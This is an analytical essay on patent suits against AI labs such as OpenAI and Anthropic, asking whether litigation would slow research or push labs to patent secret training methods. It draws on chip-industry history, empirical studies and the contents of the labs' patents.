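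Much of the fall comes from NPEs that used to file large numbers of cheap suits. Cedar Lane Technologies filed 52 in 2025 and only 10 in the first months of 2026. IP Edge, once the most prolific filer, now says it wants fewer and bigger cases. It told Bloomberg that it had arranged more than $120 million in insurance-backed funding opportunities within a year. A frontier lab is a natural target for bigger cases because the possible award is large enough to justify years of litigation.

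AI patents are also becoming more common. The patent office granted more than 32,000 in its main machine-learning category in 2025, up from 426 in 2008. Cohen expects lawsuits to follow with a delay, as they did with smartphones, and so do lawyers quoted in *Should we expect a wave of AI patent cases?* (Robert, 2026). The lawyers point to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which has sued Microsoft twice and Amazon once since May 2026, most recently over a chip design used in Microsoft's data centers. In April, a text-analysis company sued Microsoft over search in its Copilot assistant, using patents that go back to 2007 (*Microsoft's Copilot Targeted in Inventor's AI Search Patent Suit*, Bloomberg Law, 2026).

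A wave of patent suits is plausible, though the patent lawyers predicting one also have an interest in attracting clients. Universities have been doing AI research for decades, and if the Tennessee foundation wins a large payment, others will look through their old patents. An activist might be able to buy some of those patents, but would have to outbid people who expect to make money from them.

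### Training abroad

All five suits rely on US patents. PatSnap lists six members of MITII's patent family, all American. Under the BlackBerry ruling, a lab could therefore escape many claims on training methods by performing one step of the method abroad.

To avoid a patent, a lab could move a training run abroad without moving the whole company. A run takes months and produces a file that can be sent back, so an extra tenth of a second of delay between continents makes no difference. But the lab would need a large enough data center abroad, and enough electricity, chips and export permits to run it. OpenAI has projects in Norway and the United Arab Emirates, but the capacity Many Worlds describes in Texas comes with contracts worth about $22.4 billion. A license would probably cost less than moving a major run, if the patent owner were willing to sell one.

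Moving abroad would also do little against patents on features that customers use. Many Worlds alleges infringement by search and memory functions that run whenever an American asks ChatGPT certain questions. OpenAI could move those servers too, but patent claims on a whole system can still apply if customers in the United States control and benefit from it, as they did in the case against RIM.

Flinn and Moneypenny's patent claim suggests another way around the problem, because it covers using a network trained in a certain way, not just the training. If a lab trained such a model in Norway and ran it in Texas, the patent owner could argue that the infringement took place in Texas. A well-advised activist would write claims like this, but each would cover only the kind of use it describes. The owner would also have to prove how the lab trained the model, and most of the evidence would be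 in another country.

### What a loss would cost OpenAI

OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's November report. Revenue plus the loss gives about $20.9 billion of spending in 92 days, or $227 million a day. (Adjusted figures usually leave out some costs, such as employees' shares, so the full total is probably higher.)

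The table compares three amounts with that spending. OpenAI does not publish its research budget on the same basis, so the last row assumes research is half of the total.

| Amount | Share of the quarter's revenue | Share of the quarter's spending | Time OpenAI takes to spend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 million, to defend one large NPE suit | 0.04% | 0.02% | 25 minutes |
| $612.5 million, RIM's payment to NTP | 6.1% | 2.9% | 2.7 days |
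| $2.1 billion, a 20% research cut for one quarter | 21% | 10% | 9 days |

A plaintiff would need nearly $20 billion from OpenAI to take as large a share of its yearly revenue as NTP took of RIM's. That is more than four times what US courts awarded in all patent cases in 2024.

The 20% figure, which comes from companies that settled with or lost to NPEs between 2005 and 2015, looks far more threatening. If research is half of OpenAI's spending, a 20% cut to research would remove $8.4 billion a year. The cut would be $5 billion if research is 30% of spending and almost $12 billion if it is 70%. But patent owners would have to collect a BlackBerry-sized payment about every four weeks to take $8.4 billion a year. Without payments that large, the cut would have to come from a change in what OpenAI's managers or investors want.

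There are good reasons to doubt such a change would happen. A frontier lab depends far more on research than the average company in the 20% study did, and if it cuts research, it risks falling behind competitors whose models its customers could switch to within days. Much of its spending is also committed years ahead, like the Texas computing capacity, so managers who wanted to save money after a settlement might cut other spending first. The lawsuits also probably didn't cause all of the 20% change the study found.

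OpenAI's losses could make it either less or more vulnerable to a patent suit. The company already spends twice its revenue, so it doesn't pay for research out of profits, and a $612.5 million settlement would only raise its quarterly loss from $10.9 billion to $11.5 billion. But it depends on investors to cover that loss. If they were already losing patience, a large verdict or an injunction could do more damage than the payment itself.

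Royalties are a more serious long-term cost than a single payment because they grow with sales. One patent owner with a 1% royalty would have collected $100 million from OpenAI in the third quarter. Ten would have collected $1 billion, nearly 5% of the company's spending. Courts are supposed to limit a royalty to the value the patented feature adds, so 1% of all revenue would be a lot for one way of searching files. The patents are also recent, which limits past damages. The vector-search patent was issued in May 2025, so Many Worlds could seek damages for less than 16 months of past use when it sued.

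Even a real 20% cut might not delay a fast-growing lab by much. If its research budget doubled every year and the suits kept it permanently 20% below that path, the lab would reach each level of spending about four months late:

Delay = 12 months × log₂(1 / 0.8) ≈ 3.9 months

The cut would delay the lab by about two and a half months if its budget tripled every year, but by almost 15 months if its budget grew 20% a year.

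## How lawsuits drove chip makers to patent more

American chip makers began to patent far more of their research in the mid-1980s, after watching other companies lose patent suits. This is the best evidence for the fear, raised on LessWrong, that suing AI labs would make them patent methods they now keep secret. But the companies that the chip makers feared sold products, so a chip maker with enough patents could threaten to sue them back. That threat wouldn't work against a non-practicing entity (NPE), which sells no products.

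### Polaroid, Kodak and Texas Instruments

Congress created the Federal Circuit in 1982, and the new court's rulings made patents harder to invalidate. Most companies took a few years to notice. Polaroid's 1976 lawsuit against Kodak got their attention in January 1986, when an injunction forced Kodak out of the instant-camera business.

For *The patent paradox revisited*, Hall and Ziedonis (2001) asked patent managers and executives at seven chip companies why they had started to patent more. Some said that before the Kodak case, a company caught infringing expected to pay royalties on its past use, which on average cost slightly less than paying from the start. After the case, companies worried about being shut down. One interviewee pointed out that losing a week's production at a large plant could cost millions of dollars. The paper dates Polaroid's damages of almost $1 billion to 1986,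 but the court only set them in 1990, so the injunction probably did more than the damages to change the chip makers' behavior.

Texas Instruments gave chip makers another reason to patent more. In 1985 and 1986 it successfully sued foreign chip makers over patents on the basic design of the integrated circuit and on manufacturing steps such as sealing a chip in its casing. It then charged other companies higher royalties, and AT&T, IBM and Motorola began demanding more for their patents too. One executive estimated that a new manufacturer would have to spend $100 million to $200 million on licenses for basic manufacturing principles and would get no currently useful technology in return.

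### Twice as many patents per research dollar

In surveys from 1983 and 1994, research managers at chip makers ranked patents among the least effective ways to profit from research. Their companies relied more on secrecy, getting to market first, and skill in design and manufacturing. Yet between 1982 and 1992, the industry's patenting rose from about 0.3 to about 0.6 patents per million inflation-adjusted dollars spent on research. The rate for American manufacturing as a whole barely changed.

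Managers at chip makers called patenting the inventions they already had "harvesting". One manufacturer owned 30 patents in 1990 and was later filing more than 300 applications a year. Another went from about 100 applications in 1993 to more than 650 in 1996, while its research budget stayed fairly stable. It had "a lot of patentable inventions sitting around" that it had never bothered to patent.

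Hall and Ziedonis then looked for the same behavior among 95 publicly traded American chip companies from 1979 to 1995. If companies were patenting because they feared a shutdown, the ones with the most expensive factories should have increased their patenting the most. The table, calculated from the study's estimates for 34 companies that were already public before 1984, shows how many more patents a company would file if it had twice as much research spending or plant and equipment per employee.

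| Period | Twice the research spending | Twice the plant and equipment |
|---|---|---|
| 1979–1983 | 37% more patents | 2% fewer |
| 1984–1988 | 44% more | 9% more |
| 1989–1993 | 3% more | 49% more |

The 2% and 9% are not statistically distinguishable from zero, but the 49% is. By the 1990s, a company's patent count depended heavily on the size of the factories it had to protect and hardly at all on how much research it did. That makes sense if managers first decided how many patents they needed and then looked for inventions to patent.

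Better research tools could also have contributed to the surge by producing more inventions per dollar. In that case the quality of the average patent should have held steady, while harvesting should have lowered it. Chip patents were cited 1.5 times as often as the average manufacturing patent in the early 1980s and 1.4 times as often later, which only weakly supports harvesting. New companies that designed chips without owning factories also patented heavily, partly to attract venture capital, but they did too little of the industry's research to account for the rise. The study leaves out IBM, Motorola and the Asian manufacturers, whose accounts don't separate chip research from other research. Even so, the timing, the interviews and the pattern across companies all fit the lawsuit explanation, and the suits probably caused much of the surge.

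The suits did not visibly slow the industry. Research intensity at the established companies declined only slightly after 1982, and the useful life of a new chip factory fell from ten years to little more than five because the technology was moving faster.

### What the chip makers gave away

A company can file many more patents without revealing its most valuable secrets. Several of the managers said patents were so hard to value that negotiators sometimes just counted them. A company can raise its count by patenting minor inventions, and chip makers kept relying on secrecy to protect other things. An AI lab could likewise file several hundred patents on small features and keep its best training methods secret.

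It may also be too late for a lab to patent some of its older secrets. A company that sells products made with a secret process for more than a year loses the right to patent that process, and in *Celanese v. ITC* (2024) the Federal Circuit confirmed that the 2011 patent reform had not changed this. If courts treat selling access to a model like selling a product, a lab can no longer patent a secret training method it used to make a model that went on sale two years ago.

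Labs also have less reason than the chip makers did to fear a shutdown. In the mid-1990s a chip factory cost more than $1 billion, and its owner couldn't easily replace a manufacturing step that the whole production line depended on. AI data centers cost much more, but a lab can use the same computers to train its next model in a different way. Removing a patented method from a finished model would be harder, since the lab might have to retrain the model. Since the 2006 eBay ruling, plaintiffs that don't compete with the defendant have rarely won the kind of court order that closed Kodak's instant-camera business.

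### How a portfolio deters a rival

Suppose chip maker A expects to win $60 million on average if it sues chip maker B. A suit costs each side $4 million in legal fees. If B has no patents, A expects to gain $56 million after fees, so it sues.

If B has a large portfolio, its lawyers search A's products for something that infringes. Suppose they find enough for a countersuit that would cost A $50 million on average. Each side now has to pay $8 million to litigate two cases, so A's expected gain drops to $60 million − $50 million − $8 million, or $2 million. B expects to lose $18 million. Both would do better to sign a cross-license in which B pays A the $10 million difference between their claims. Without a portfolio, B would have had to pay about $60 million.

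The number of patents matters because B can't know in advance which of them A will infringe. If each patent has an independent chance *h* of covering something A sells, then with *N* patents:

Chance of having at least one usable patent = 1 − (1 − *h*)^*N*

Value of the countersuit = that chance × royalty rate × A's sales

With *h* at 1%, ten patents give B about a 10% chance of having at least one it can use to countersue. A hundred patents raise the chance to 63%, and three hundred raise it to 95%. If A has sales of $2.5 billion and a court would set a 2% royalty, the threat is worth about $5 million with ten patents, $32 million with a hundred, and $48 million with three hundred. This is why one manufacturer's goal was simply to own 1,000 patents by the year 2000.

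A patent can deter a rival only if its owner can tell that the rival infringes it, which is hard when the patented method is used in a training run. A lab that wanted to deter other labs would therefore do better to patent visible features, such as how an assistant searches files or asks for permission, than the hidden methods whose disclosure worries people.

### Why it doesn't deter an NPE

When the plaintiff is an NPE, the sales figure in the formula is zero, so a countersuit is worth nothing however many patents the lab owns. An activist that refuses to license also has no use for a cross-license, because it doesn't want to build anything.

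A portfolio can still help if a competitor is behind the suit. In patent privateering, a company sells patents to an NPE, expecting it to sue the company's rivals. The rivals may not know who supplied the patents. *Patent Privateering* (Kim, Valentine and colleagues, 2025) found that, from 2003 to 2021, companies sold more patents to NPEs when they had technologically strong rivals that tended to sue back, and that the NPEs were especially likely to use those patents against the seller's rivals. The effect on sales was small. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of pressure from such rivals raised the number of patents sold to NPEs by about 4%.

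If an activist sued AI labs over patents it had bought from Microsoft or Google, the other labs might have some reason to build portfolios, because they would need patents of their own to sue the seller in return. They would have no such reason if the activist had invented the method itself or bought the patent from a university, since there would be no competitor to sue.

### What a sued lab could do instead

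The most direct response is to attack the patent with prior art, which doesn't require the lab to describe its own methods.

A company could also pay to keep patents out of NPEs' hands. RPX charges its members a yearly fee and buys patents, or licenses to patents, that might otherwise be used to sue them. This differs from a patent pool, in which several owners license their patents on a shared technology, such as a video format, as a package. *Defensive and offensive acquisition services* describes companies like RPX as a way to share the risks and costs of litigation. RPX could outbid an activist for a patent that is for sale, but it couldn't buy one from an activist who refuses to sell.

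The LOT Network, which Google and several other companies founded in 2014, tries to solve the problem earlier by having members agree that if any of them sells a patent to a company that makes its money from patent suits, all the other members automatically get a license. A sale to an activist might not trigger the license, because the test is how much of the buyer's revenue comes from asserting patents, and an activist's money would come from donors. The network also doesn't cover patents that never belonged to a member. Neither RPX nor LOT requires a lab to reveal anything about its research.

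A lab could also rely on Section 273 of the Patent Act, which gives a defense to companies that used a method commercially at least a year before someone else filed for a patent on it. Suppose a lab began using a training trick in a commercial model in January 2026, and an activist independently invented it and applied for a patent that October. The defense wouldn't apply, because the lab started only nine months before the filing. If the activist had filed in February 2027, the lab could have kept using the trick for free.

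The defense has other limits:

- The use must have taken place in the United States, so a training run in Norway doesn't count.
- The lab must prove its earlier use by clear and convincing evidence, which means keeping dated records of methods it may have told hardly anyone about.
- It generally doesn't apply if a university owned the invention when it was made. This would still be true after the university sold the patent to an activist.

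This defense also doesn't help in the pending suits against OpenAI and Anthropic, because the patents in those suits claim dates from before either company sold anything. A lab that relies on it has to admit using the method, which would help a plaintiff who had been struggling to prove hidden use. The public would probably learn little from the admission, since a protective order would normally cover it.

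Defensive publication, which creates prior art against other people's future patents, does reveal the method. IBM ran a journal for this from 1958 to 1998. A lab could do the same with a blog post, or by applying for a patent. Once the patent office publishes an application, it counts against other people's patents from its filing date, and the lab has about 18 months to withdraw it if it decides to stay secret after all. (A withdrawn application that nobody ever sees blocks nothing.)

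Publishing a method can't defeat a patent with an earlier date, so it can't help against a suit that has already begun. It makes sense only if the lab expects someone else to patent the method soon. In the earlier example of an owner who refuses every license, the possible injunction gave the defendant an expected loss of $32 million. If there is a 2% chance that an activist will patent a method, publishing it first saves the lab about $640,000 on average. But a method that cuts a $1 billion training budget by 5% saves $50 million, and publishing it would let every competitor save money too. The lab would keep that method secret and publish methods its competitors probably already know.

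### Do companies threatened by NPEs patent more?

The best support for the backfire argument outside the chip industry comes from *Innovating on a Legal Minefield* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a study of information technology companies before and after the 2011 reform that created inter partes review. Once the reform reduced the risk from infringement suits, the companies applied for fewer patents, especially on software and on small improvements to their existing technology, and bought more patents from others. If the lower risk caused the drop in applications, a higher risk could plausibly increase them.

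However, inter partes review also made it easier to strike down the companies' own patents. They may have filed fewer because patents had become less valuable, not because they felt safer. The reform also affected suits between competitors, where defensive patents do work.

State laws against bad-faith patent demands are a better test, because they were aimed at NPEs. In *Legal Shields, Hidden Costs*, Han, Yin and Rai (2026) used the different dates of these laws to study 900 information technology companies from 2012 to 2019. After a state passed a law, companies there applied for more patents, mostly on improvements to existing technology. The increase was larger among companies that had been more exposed to NPE suits. Liu and colleagues found a decrease in the same kind of patenting, although the laws in both studies reduced the risk of litigation. If the state laws' effect also works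 in reverse, a greater threat from NPEs would lead to fewer patents. Mezzanotti's finding that patenting rose after the eBay ruling is consistent with this.

Few studies track a company's patenting after an NPE sues it. An early draft of the study behind the 20% figure for research spending did, and found that companies that settled or lost later produced about 64 fewer new patents than companies whose cases were dismissed. This result has the same weaknesses as the draft's other findings, but it shows no sign of a patent race.

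The suits affect other companies too. Kim and colleagues found that after a company sold a patent to an NPE, its rivals filed fewer patents in the same area. The rivals also became less likely to cite the sold patent in their own applications, which may have been prudent, because companies whose patents cited NPE-owned ones were more likely to be sued. A patent application publicly describes what a company is working on, so anyone looking for companies to sue can read it.

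Some companies change their research to avoid being sued. Huang and colleagues found in *Escaping the patent trolls* that companies with technology related to a defendant's moved their research into other areas. According to *Chilling Effects of Patent Trolls*, such companies spent more on research to develop workarounds, but the extra spending produced less valuable or less cited patents. Smith School of Business reports that in a sample of 100 technology companies at risk, 42 mentioned research on workarounds and 44 had taken a license or paid royalties. Diverting research in these ways would count as a slowdown that doesn't appear in research budgets, and it would be hard to notice at an AI lab, where spending is rising quickly for other reasons.

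*Defensive and offensive acquisition services* cites the venture capitalist Izhar Armony, who sees the most sophisticated technology companies responding to NPEs by filing more patents, not fewer, while also buying more, signing more cross-licenses and joining groups like RPX. That is believable for large companies, which face both NPEs and competitors and don't need to choose one defense. But competitors, rather than NPEs, give them a reason to file patents.

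### Do they become more secretive?

There is little evidence on secrecy, and it weighs against the argument that lawsuits would backfire. In *Patent litigation and narrative R&D disclosures*, Huang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that after 34 states passed laws against bad-faith patent demands, companies wrote significantly more about their research, especially those most exposed to NPEs. The increase was smaller where competition was fierce, presumably because those companies had other reasons to keep quiet.

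If NPEs make companies cautious about describing their research, more suits should make labs disclose less. But a lab could give fewer general descriptions of its research and still publish as many patents and technical papers, which reveal much more. None of these studies measures whether engineers at sued companies publish fewer papers, though Google's chip engineers kept publishing during the Singular suit.

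## What patents reveal, and what AI labs choose to patent

If lawsuits pushed an AI lab to patent more, competitors would benefit only from patents that contained something useful they didn't already know. Scholars disagree about how often that happens. CEPR's *Patent publication and innovation* quotes a legal scholar who thinks patent disclosures play "an insignificant role" in spreading research between companies. The best evidence against this view comes from a law that made American inventors publish earlier.

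### Publishing applications after 18 months

Before 2000, the US patent office kept an application secret until it granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average. The public never saw rejected applications. The American Inventors Protection Act of 1999 introduced today's rule, under which the office publishes applications after 18 months unless the inventors forgo foreign patents and opt out. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had written to the Senate to oppose the change, arguing that it would harm inventors and reduce the flow of new inventions.

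Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, used the law to measure the effects of publication. Because the dot-com crash came at about the same time, they couldn't just compare patents from before and after. They took 316,563 US applications filed between 1998 and 2003, each with a "twin" for the same invention at the European Patent Office, which had always published after 18 months. They counted how often later patents cited the US and European versions, then compared the two using difference-in-differences.

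Because of the law, US patents received 14.7% more citations over ten years, and the average wait for their first few citations fell by 25% to 29%.

Part of the shorter wait is automatic, because nobody can cite an application that is still secret. The increase in total citations is better evidence that people learned something. But patent examiners add many citations, and early publication makes applications easier for them to find, so some of the 14.7% increase may come from examiners' better searches. The effect was strongest in fields where applicants most often opted out of early publication, presumably because they valued secrecy more, and AI training is probably such a field.

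Companies also did more research after the law. Hegde and colleagues report, in the version published in 2023, that listed companies raised their R&D spending by 4% in fields where publication sped up by an extra 16 months or so. Applicants abandoned fewer applications, and near-identical inventions became less common, which suggests that companies wasted less effort on the same problems. Published patents can therefore help a whole industry move faster, which would work against anyone trying to slow AI.

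The law only sped up the publication of inventions that their owners had already decided to patent. A lab that patented a trade secret would make a bigger change, because it might otherwise have kept the method secret for many years.

### Inventions the government kept secret

A closer comparison is the Second World War. Between 1940 and 1945, the US patent office ordered more than 11,000 applicants to keep their inventions secret, in fields such as radar, cryptography and synthetic materials. That was about one application in 25. Anyone who broke an order risked two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. In November 1945 the office lifted nearly all the remaining orders at once, so the secrecy could have lasted anywhere from a few months for a 1945 invention to five years for one from 1940.

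*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) compares secret patents with ordinary ones from the same field and year. Among patent owners without wartime research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940, after adjusting for the same difference among ordinary patents. Most of the gap came from inventions that others patented three or four years later, and it faded after that. Long secrecy therefore seems to have reduced follow-on work for a few years without suppressing the ideas permanently.

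The orders also kept the information from the public. Gross identified 1,143 words that first appeared in patent titles during the war, almost 100 of them in secret patents. The use of those words in other patents and in books jumped in 1945, when the orders ended.

This supports the fear behind the backfire argument, because it shows that secrecy can hold other inventors back for years. But a wartime order was much stricter than a trade secret. It could keep a company from selling the invention at all, so the lack of products may explain some of the missing follow-on work. An AI lab that keeps a method secret can still use it in its products, and competitors can see from those products what is possible. Its researchers can also move to a competitor, since California doesn't enforce noncompete agreements. They aren't supposed to take secrets with them, but general know-how is hard to leave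 behind. Competitors would therefore probably learn less from a patent on the same method than other inventors learned from the wartime patents.

### Do researchers read patents?

Lisa Larrimore Ouellette, a law professor at Stanford, surveyed 211 nanotechnology researchers and described the results on IPWatchdog (2013). She found that 64% had read patents, and that 60% of those who read them for the science found useful technical information. One researcher trusted patents more than papers because academics "purposely remove essential steps". But only 38% of those who had read patents thought they could reproduce the inventions in them.

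Only three of the 211 seemed to avoid patents for fear of being sued for willful infringement. A commenter doubted this figure, reasoning that people who know about willful infringement would not admit to it.

Ouellette expected very different results for software developers. Biotechnology and chemistry researchers rely on patents more than those in other fields, which makes sense because a drug patent has to identify the molecule. A software patent can describe a method with a diagram and leave the reader to write the program. Papers and open code also give AI researchers a fast alternative to patents. *Interpreting Paper-to-Patent Citations in AI-Related PMC Articles* (2026) found that biomedical papers involving AI rarely cite patents. That is weak evidence about frontier labs, whose engineers may read patents they never cite.

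A lab could also write its patents so that they reveal little. Ouellette and Reinecke (2026), in *Examining Patent Disclosures*, found that examiners and courts focus on whether an invention is new and seldom check whether the patent's instructions work. Examiners have little time, and technical disputes over whether the instructions work are hard to resolve before a trial.

AI makes the check harder still. In *Disclosing the undisclosable*, Rao (2026) points out that a model can give different outputs for the same prompt, so someone who follows the patent's instructions may not get the same result. The patent office sometimes objects that an AI application describes too little. In two cases that Rao discusses, its appeals board rejected one application on that ground and overturned an examiner's similar objection to the other.

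### What OpenAI and Anthropic own

PatentVest's *What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?* (July 2026) attributes 69 patent families to OpenAI. A family is normally all the filings on one invention, in any country. OpenAI filed 49 of the families itself, none before mid-2022. Of the other 20, 16 came from the chip-design start-up Rain Neuromorphics and four from the database start-up Rockset. Anthropic has about 17 families but filed only about one itself, on an agent that operates software. Nearly all the rest appear to have started at IBM, some of them years before Anthropic existed.

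OpenAI's own 49 patent families represent fewer than 49 inventions, because PatentVest's list often counts a US application and an international application for the same invention as two families. PatentVest estimates that OpenAI has 34 to 36 distinct inventions. It applies that estimate to all 69 families, but the figure must refer to the 49. The 20 families from the start-ups are nearly all different from each other, so if the estimate covered all 69, only about 15 inventions would be OpenAI's own. The document numbers also show that only 26 of the 49 are granted US patents, while the rest are still applications.

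Anthropic's purchases suggest a way for a lab to build a patent portfolio without disclosing its own methods. The IBM patents were filed between 2016 and 2021 and would have become public whoever owned them. If Anthropic wanted patents to countersue Google or Microsoft, it could buy more old ones. An old patent might even be more useful than a new one, because its earlier date leaves less prior art to use against it.

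PatentVest interprets OpenAI as patenting what competitors can observe and keeping the rest secret. The filing dates support this. OpenAI applied to patent Canvas, its tool for editing documents with ChatGPT, three days before releasing it, and four patent filings on video generation date from February 14, 2024, the day before it announced Sora. Filing before a launch also protects a company's European patent rights, so the launches are enough to explain these dates, whether or not lawsuits played a part.

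### What a rival could learn about training

PatentVest goes too far in reporting that none of OpenAI's patents covers a model's architecture, its pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) or its alignment. One patent in the "training/scaling/safety" group of PatentVest's own table, US12073299B2, has "contrastive pre-training" in its title, and other filings cover the design of OpenAI's image and video models. The claim seems to hold for the large language models behind ChatGPT, since nothing on the list describes how OpenAI pretrains them.

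The first patent in the training group, *Multi-task automatic speech recognition system* (US12079587B1, 2024), covers Whisper, a model that turns speech into text. It describes how to collect 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts and filter out the bad transcripts. For example, the system discards a transcript written entirely in capital letters because it probably came from another speech recognition program, and a model trained on such transcripts would learn to imitate that program's output.

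The patent's legal reach is much narrower than its description. Its claim 18 covers a transformer with several features:

- Its training data includes speech with transcripts in the same language and speech with transcripts in another language.
- It predicts a marker for the language of the recording.
- It receives a marker for its task, such as transcribing or translating.
- It predicts a timestamp unless another marker tells it not to.

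A speech program that asked the user to choose the language might avoid this claim, because the model wouldn't have to predict it.

A rival would have learned almost nothing new from OpenAI's Whisper patent. OpenAI released the models and the code for running them in September 2022, and published a paper on them that December. It applied for the patent in April 2023 and received it in September 2024. The patent incorporates the whole paper by reference.

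US12073299B2 concerns embeddings, another name for the kind of vectors that Many Worlds' search patent compares. During training, the model receives a batch of matching pairs, such as questions and their answers. It has to match each question to its own answer and not to the other answers in the batch. In the usual form of this method, the probability that the model picks the right answer is

P(right answer) = exp(*s*₁/*τ*) / [exp(*s*₁/*τ*) + exp(*s*₂/*τ*) + … + exp(*sₙ*/*τ*)]

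Here *s*₁ is the similarity between the question and the right answer, the other *s* values are its similarities to the wrong answers, and *τ* controls how much small differences matter. If *τ* is 0.1 and the similarities are 0.5 for the right answer and 0.4 and 0.3 for two wrong ones, the probability is about 67%. If training changes the similarities to 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, the probability rises to 99%. The other pairs in the batch supply the wrong answers, so nobody has to collect them separately. PatentVest adds that OpenAI starts from a model it has already trained to generate text. OpenAI published this method in January 2022, in a paper with nearly the same title as the patent.

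The patent closest to today's AI agents is US11887367B1, which PatentVest puts under computer use rather than training. A model can learn to use a computer by watching people do it, but most videos don't record which keys the people pressed. The abstract of Ecoffet, Baker and colleagues, in *Using machine learning to train and use a model*, describes a solution:

1. Collect a small amount of video with a record of each action.
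2. Train a labeling model to infer the action from the video. According to PatentVest, this model can look at what happens both before and after the action, which makes the guess easier.
3. Use it to label a large amount of ordinary video.
4. Train a second model on the newly labeled video.

When the second model operates a computer, it has to choose each action using only what has happened so far.

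The nine inventors had already published the method in June 2022 and used it to teach a model to play Minecraft. In its announcement, OpenAI called the work "a step towards general computer-using agents", so competitors didn't need the patent to see where it might lead. At least one developer, si.inc, learned the method from the paper. It describes labeling recordings of ordinary computer use in the same way, and credits OpenAI's paper with first applying the method at scale.

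Some of the other filings may disclose more new information. PatentVest describes an application on web search in which a slow, elaborate assistant generates examples that train a small, fast model to reproduce its answers. OpenAI mentioned this approach publicly in 2024, but only in general terms. Another application covers using reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good choices, to decide which facts about a user ChatGPT should remember. A third covers training an agent to distinguish questions it must ask the user right away from those it can work around. OpenAI does not appear to have published papers on these methods.

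So perhaps a handful of the 49 filings reveal training methods that OpenAI hadn't already explained elsewhere. If lawsuits made it file twice as many patents of the same kind, competitors would learn another handful of methods. These methods improve particular features, and copying them would speed up AI much less than learning how OpenAI pretrains its largest models.

### Google's transformer patent

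Google has patented the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all large language models. It filed its first application on May 23, 2017, twenty days before its researchers posted the paper introducing the architecture. The patent office published the application in November 2018 and granted the patent, US10452978B2, in October 2019.

OpenAI released the first GPT model, which is based on the transformer, in June 2018, five months before Google's patent application for the transformer became public. OpenAI's researchers had learned the design from the paper "Attention Is All You Need". Other labs' patents show similar gaps.

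| Method | Paper | First patent document public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind: learning new tasks without forgetting old ones | December 2016 | January 2018 | 13 months |
| Google: the transformer | June 2017 | November 2018 | 17 months |
| OpenAI: embeddings | January 2022 | July 2024 | 30 months |
| OpenAI: learning from unlabeled video | June 2022 | January 2024 | 19 months |
| OpenAI: Whisper | December 2022 | September 2024 | 21 months |

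In each of these examples, the researchers wanted to publish, and the company also patented the work. So a patent on a famous method isn't necessarily the reason others know about it. We can't learn from these examples what happens when a lab patents a method without publishing a paper, which is the case that worries people.

The first claim of the transformer patent requires both an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. GPT models have only a decoder, so they probably don't infringe that claim. Google also owns a later patent, US11556786B2, on transformers that have only a decoder. Google isn't known to have sued anyone over either patent.

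The later patent gives OpenAI and Anthropic a good reason to want their own patents. An outside observer couldn't tell whether a lab was patenting more because it feared Google or because it was responding to non-practicing entities.

By PatentVest's count, OpenAI's patents also cite Google's about 70 times, Microsoft's 96 times and IBM's 76 times. This fits the finding in *AI Patents in the United States and China* (2026) that a few large companies own a large share of US AI patents. The study also found that Chinese AI inventors' patents rely heavily on US technology, which would be a worry if American labs began to patent their secrets. PatentVest makes a similar point about Baidu and ByteDance, which are among the ten companies whose patents cite OpenAI's most often. But each has at most about 25 such citations, since that is the count for OpenAI itself, which tops the list.

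### The DeepMind decision

Some labs may have avoided patenting training methods because they expected the patent office to reject them as abstract mathematics. *Ex parte Desjardins*, the 2025 decision on DeepMind's application, made such rejections less likely.

A neural network that learns a new task often loses its ability to do an old one, because training changes the parameters (the numbers inside the network) that the old task relied on. DeepMind's researchers first estimate how important each parameter is to the old task. They then add a penalty for changing the important ones:

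Total loss = loss on the new task + (*λ*/2) × sum over all parameters of *F* × (new value − old value)²

*F* is a parameter's importance to the old task, and *λ* sets how strongly training protects the network's performance on that task. With *λ* at 2, moving a parameter by 0.5 adds 2.5 to the loss if its importance is 10, but only 0.025 if its importance is 0.1. The network therefore learns the new task mostly by changing parameters that matter little to the old one.

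The patent office's appeals board had rejected DeepMind's method as an abstract idea. A review panel that included Squires, the office's director, reversed that ruling. It reasoned, as the court had in *Enfish*, that the invention improved how the machine itself worked. According to Solve Intelligence's *PTAB Case Studies of AI Disclosure Requirements*, the panel warned that excluding AI inventions as a category "jeopardizes America's leadership" in the technology. The office then updated its manual to discourage examiners from overusing such rejections. The panel's ruling did not give DeepMind its patent, because it left in place the board's separate finding that the method was obvious.

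The decision makes patents on training methods more attractive to labs, whether or not anyone sues them. It would also help an activist patent a training method they had invented.

### OpenAI's promise to use patents only defensively

In October 2024, a year before MITII sued it, OpenAI pledged to use its patents only defensively. Haynes Boone's *Blikshteyn in Bloomberg Law* (2024) presents the pledge as a possible sign that OpenAI was preparing for lawsuits from competitors and patent assertion entities. Dina Blikshteyn, a partner at the law firm, also saw the pledge as partly public relations, because authors, newspapers and programmers were suing OpenAI over copyright at the time.

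The best evidence that fear of lawsuits had something to do with OpenAI's patents is an outside lawyer's reading of a press statement. A company can prepare for suits before the first one arrives, as the chip makers did after watching Kodak lose. But the lawyer's reading is weak evidence of what OpenAI's managers were thinking.

Blikshteyn understood the pledge to mean that other companies could use OpenAI's patented technology as long as they didn't sue OpenAI for patent infringement. If so, the pledge makes OpenAI's disclosures more useful to competitors. A competitor could read about OpenAI's memory system in a patent and build the same thing without a license, at least until OpenAI changed its mind or sold the patent.

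PatentVest thinks OpenAI might use its patents more aggressively once it has public shareholders. That would discourage copying, but it would also give other labs a stronger reason to build their own portfolios.

### Could the lawsuits have prompted the filings?

OpenAI began filing patents more than three years before the first known patent suit against it, which MITII brought in October 2025. PatentVest could see almost nothing OpenAI filed after early 2025 because of the 18-month publication delay. So the 49 filings can't be a response to the current wave of suits, except perhaps for a few that the patent office granted unusually fast. OpenAI's growth from a research group into a company with products, investors and large competitors explains them better.

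It is too early to tell whether the current suits will lead to more patents. The table shows when the patent office would normally publish any application prompted by each suit.

| Suit | Filed | Public if the lab applied the same day | Public if it applied three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITII v. OpenAI | October 2025 | April 2027 | July 2027 |
| University of Tennessee Research Foundation v. Anthropic | July 2026 | January 2028 | April 2028 |
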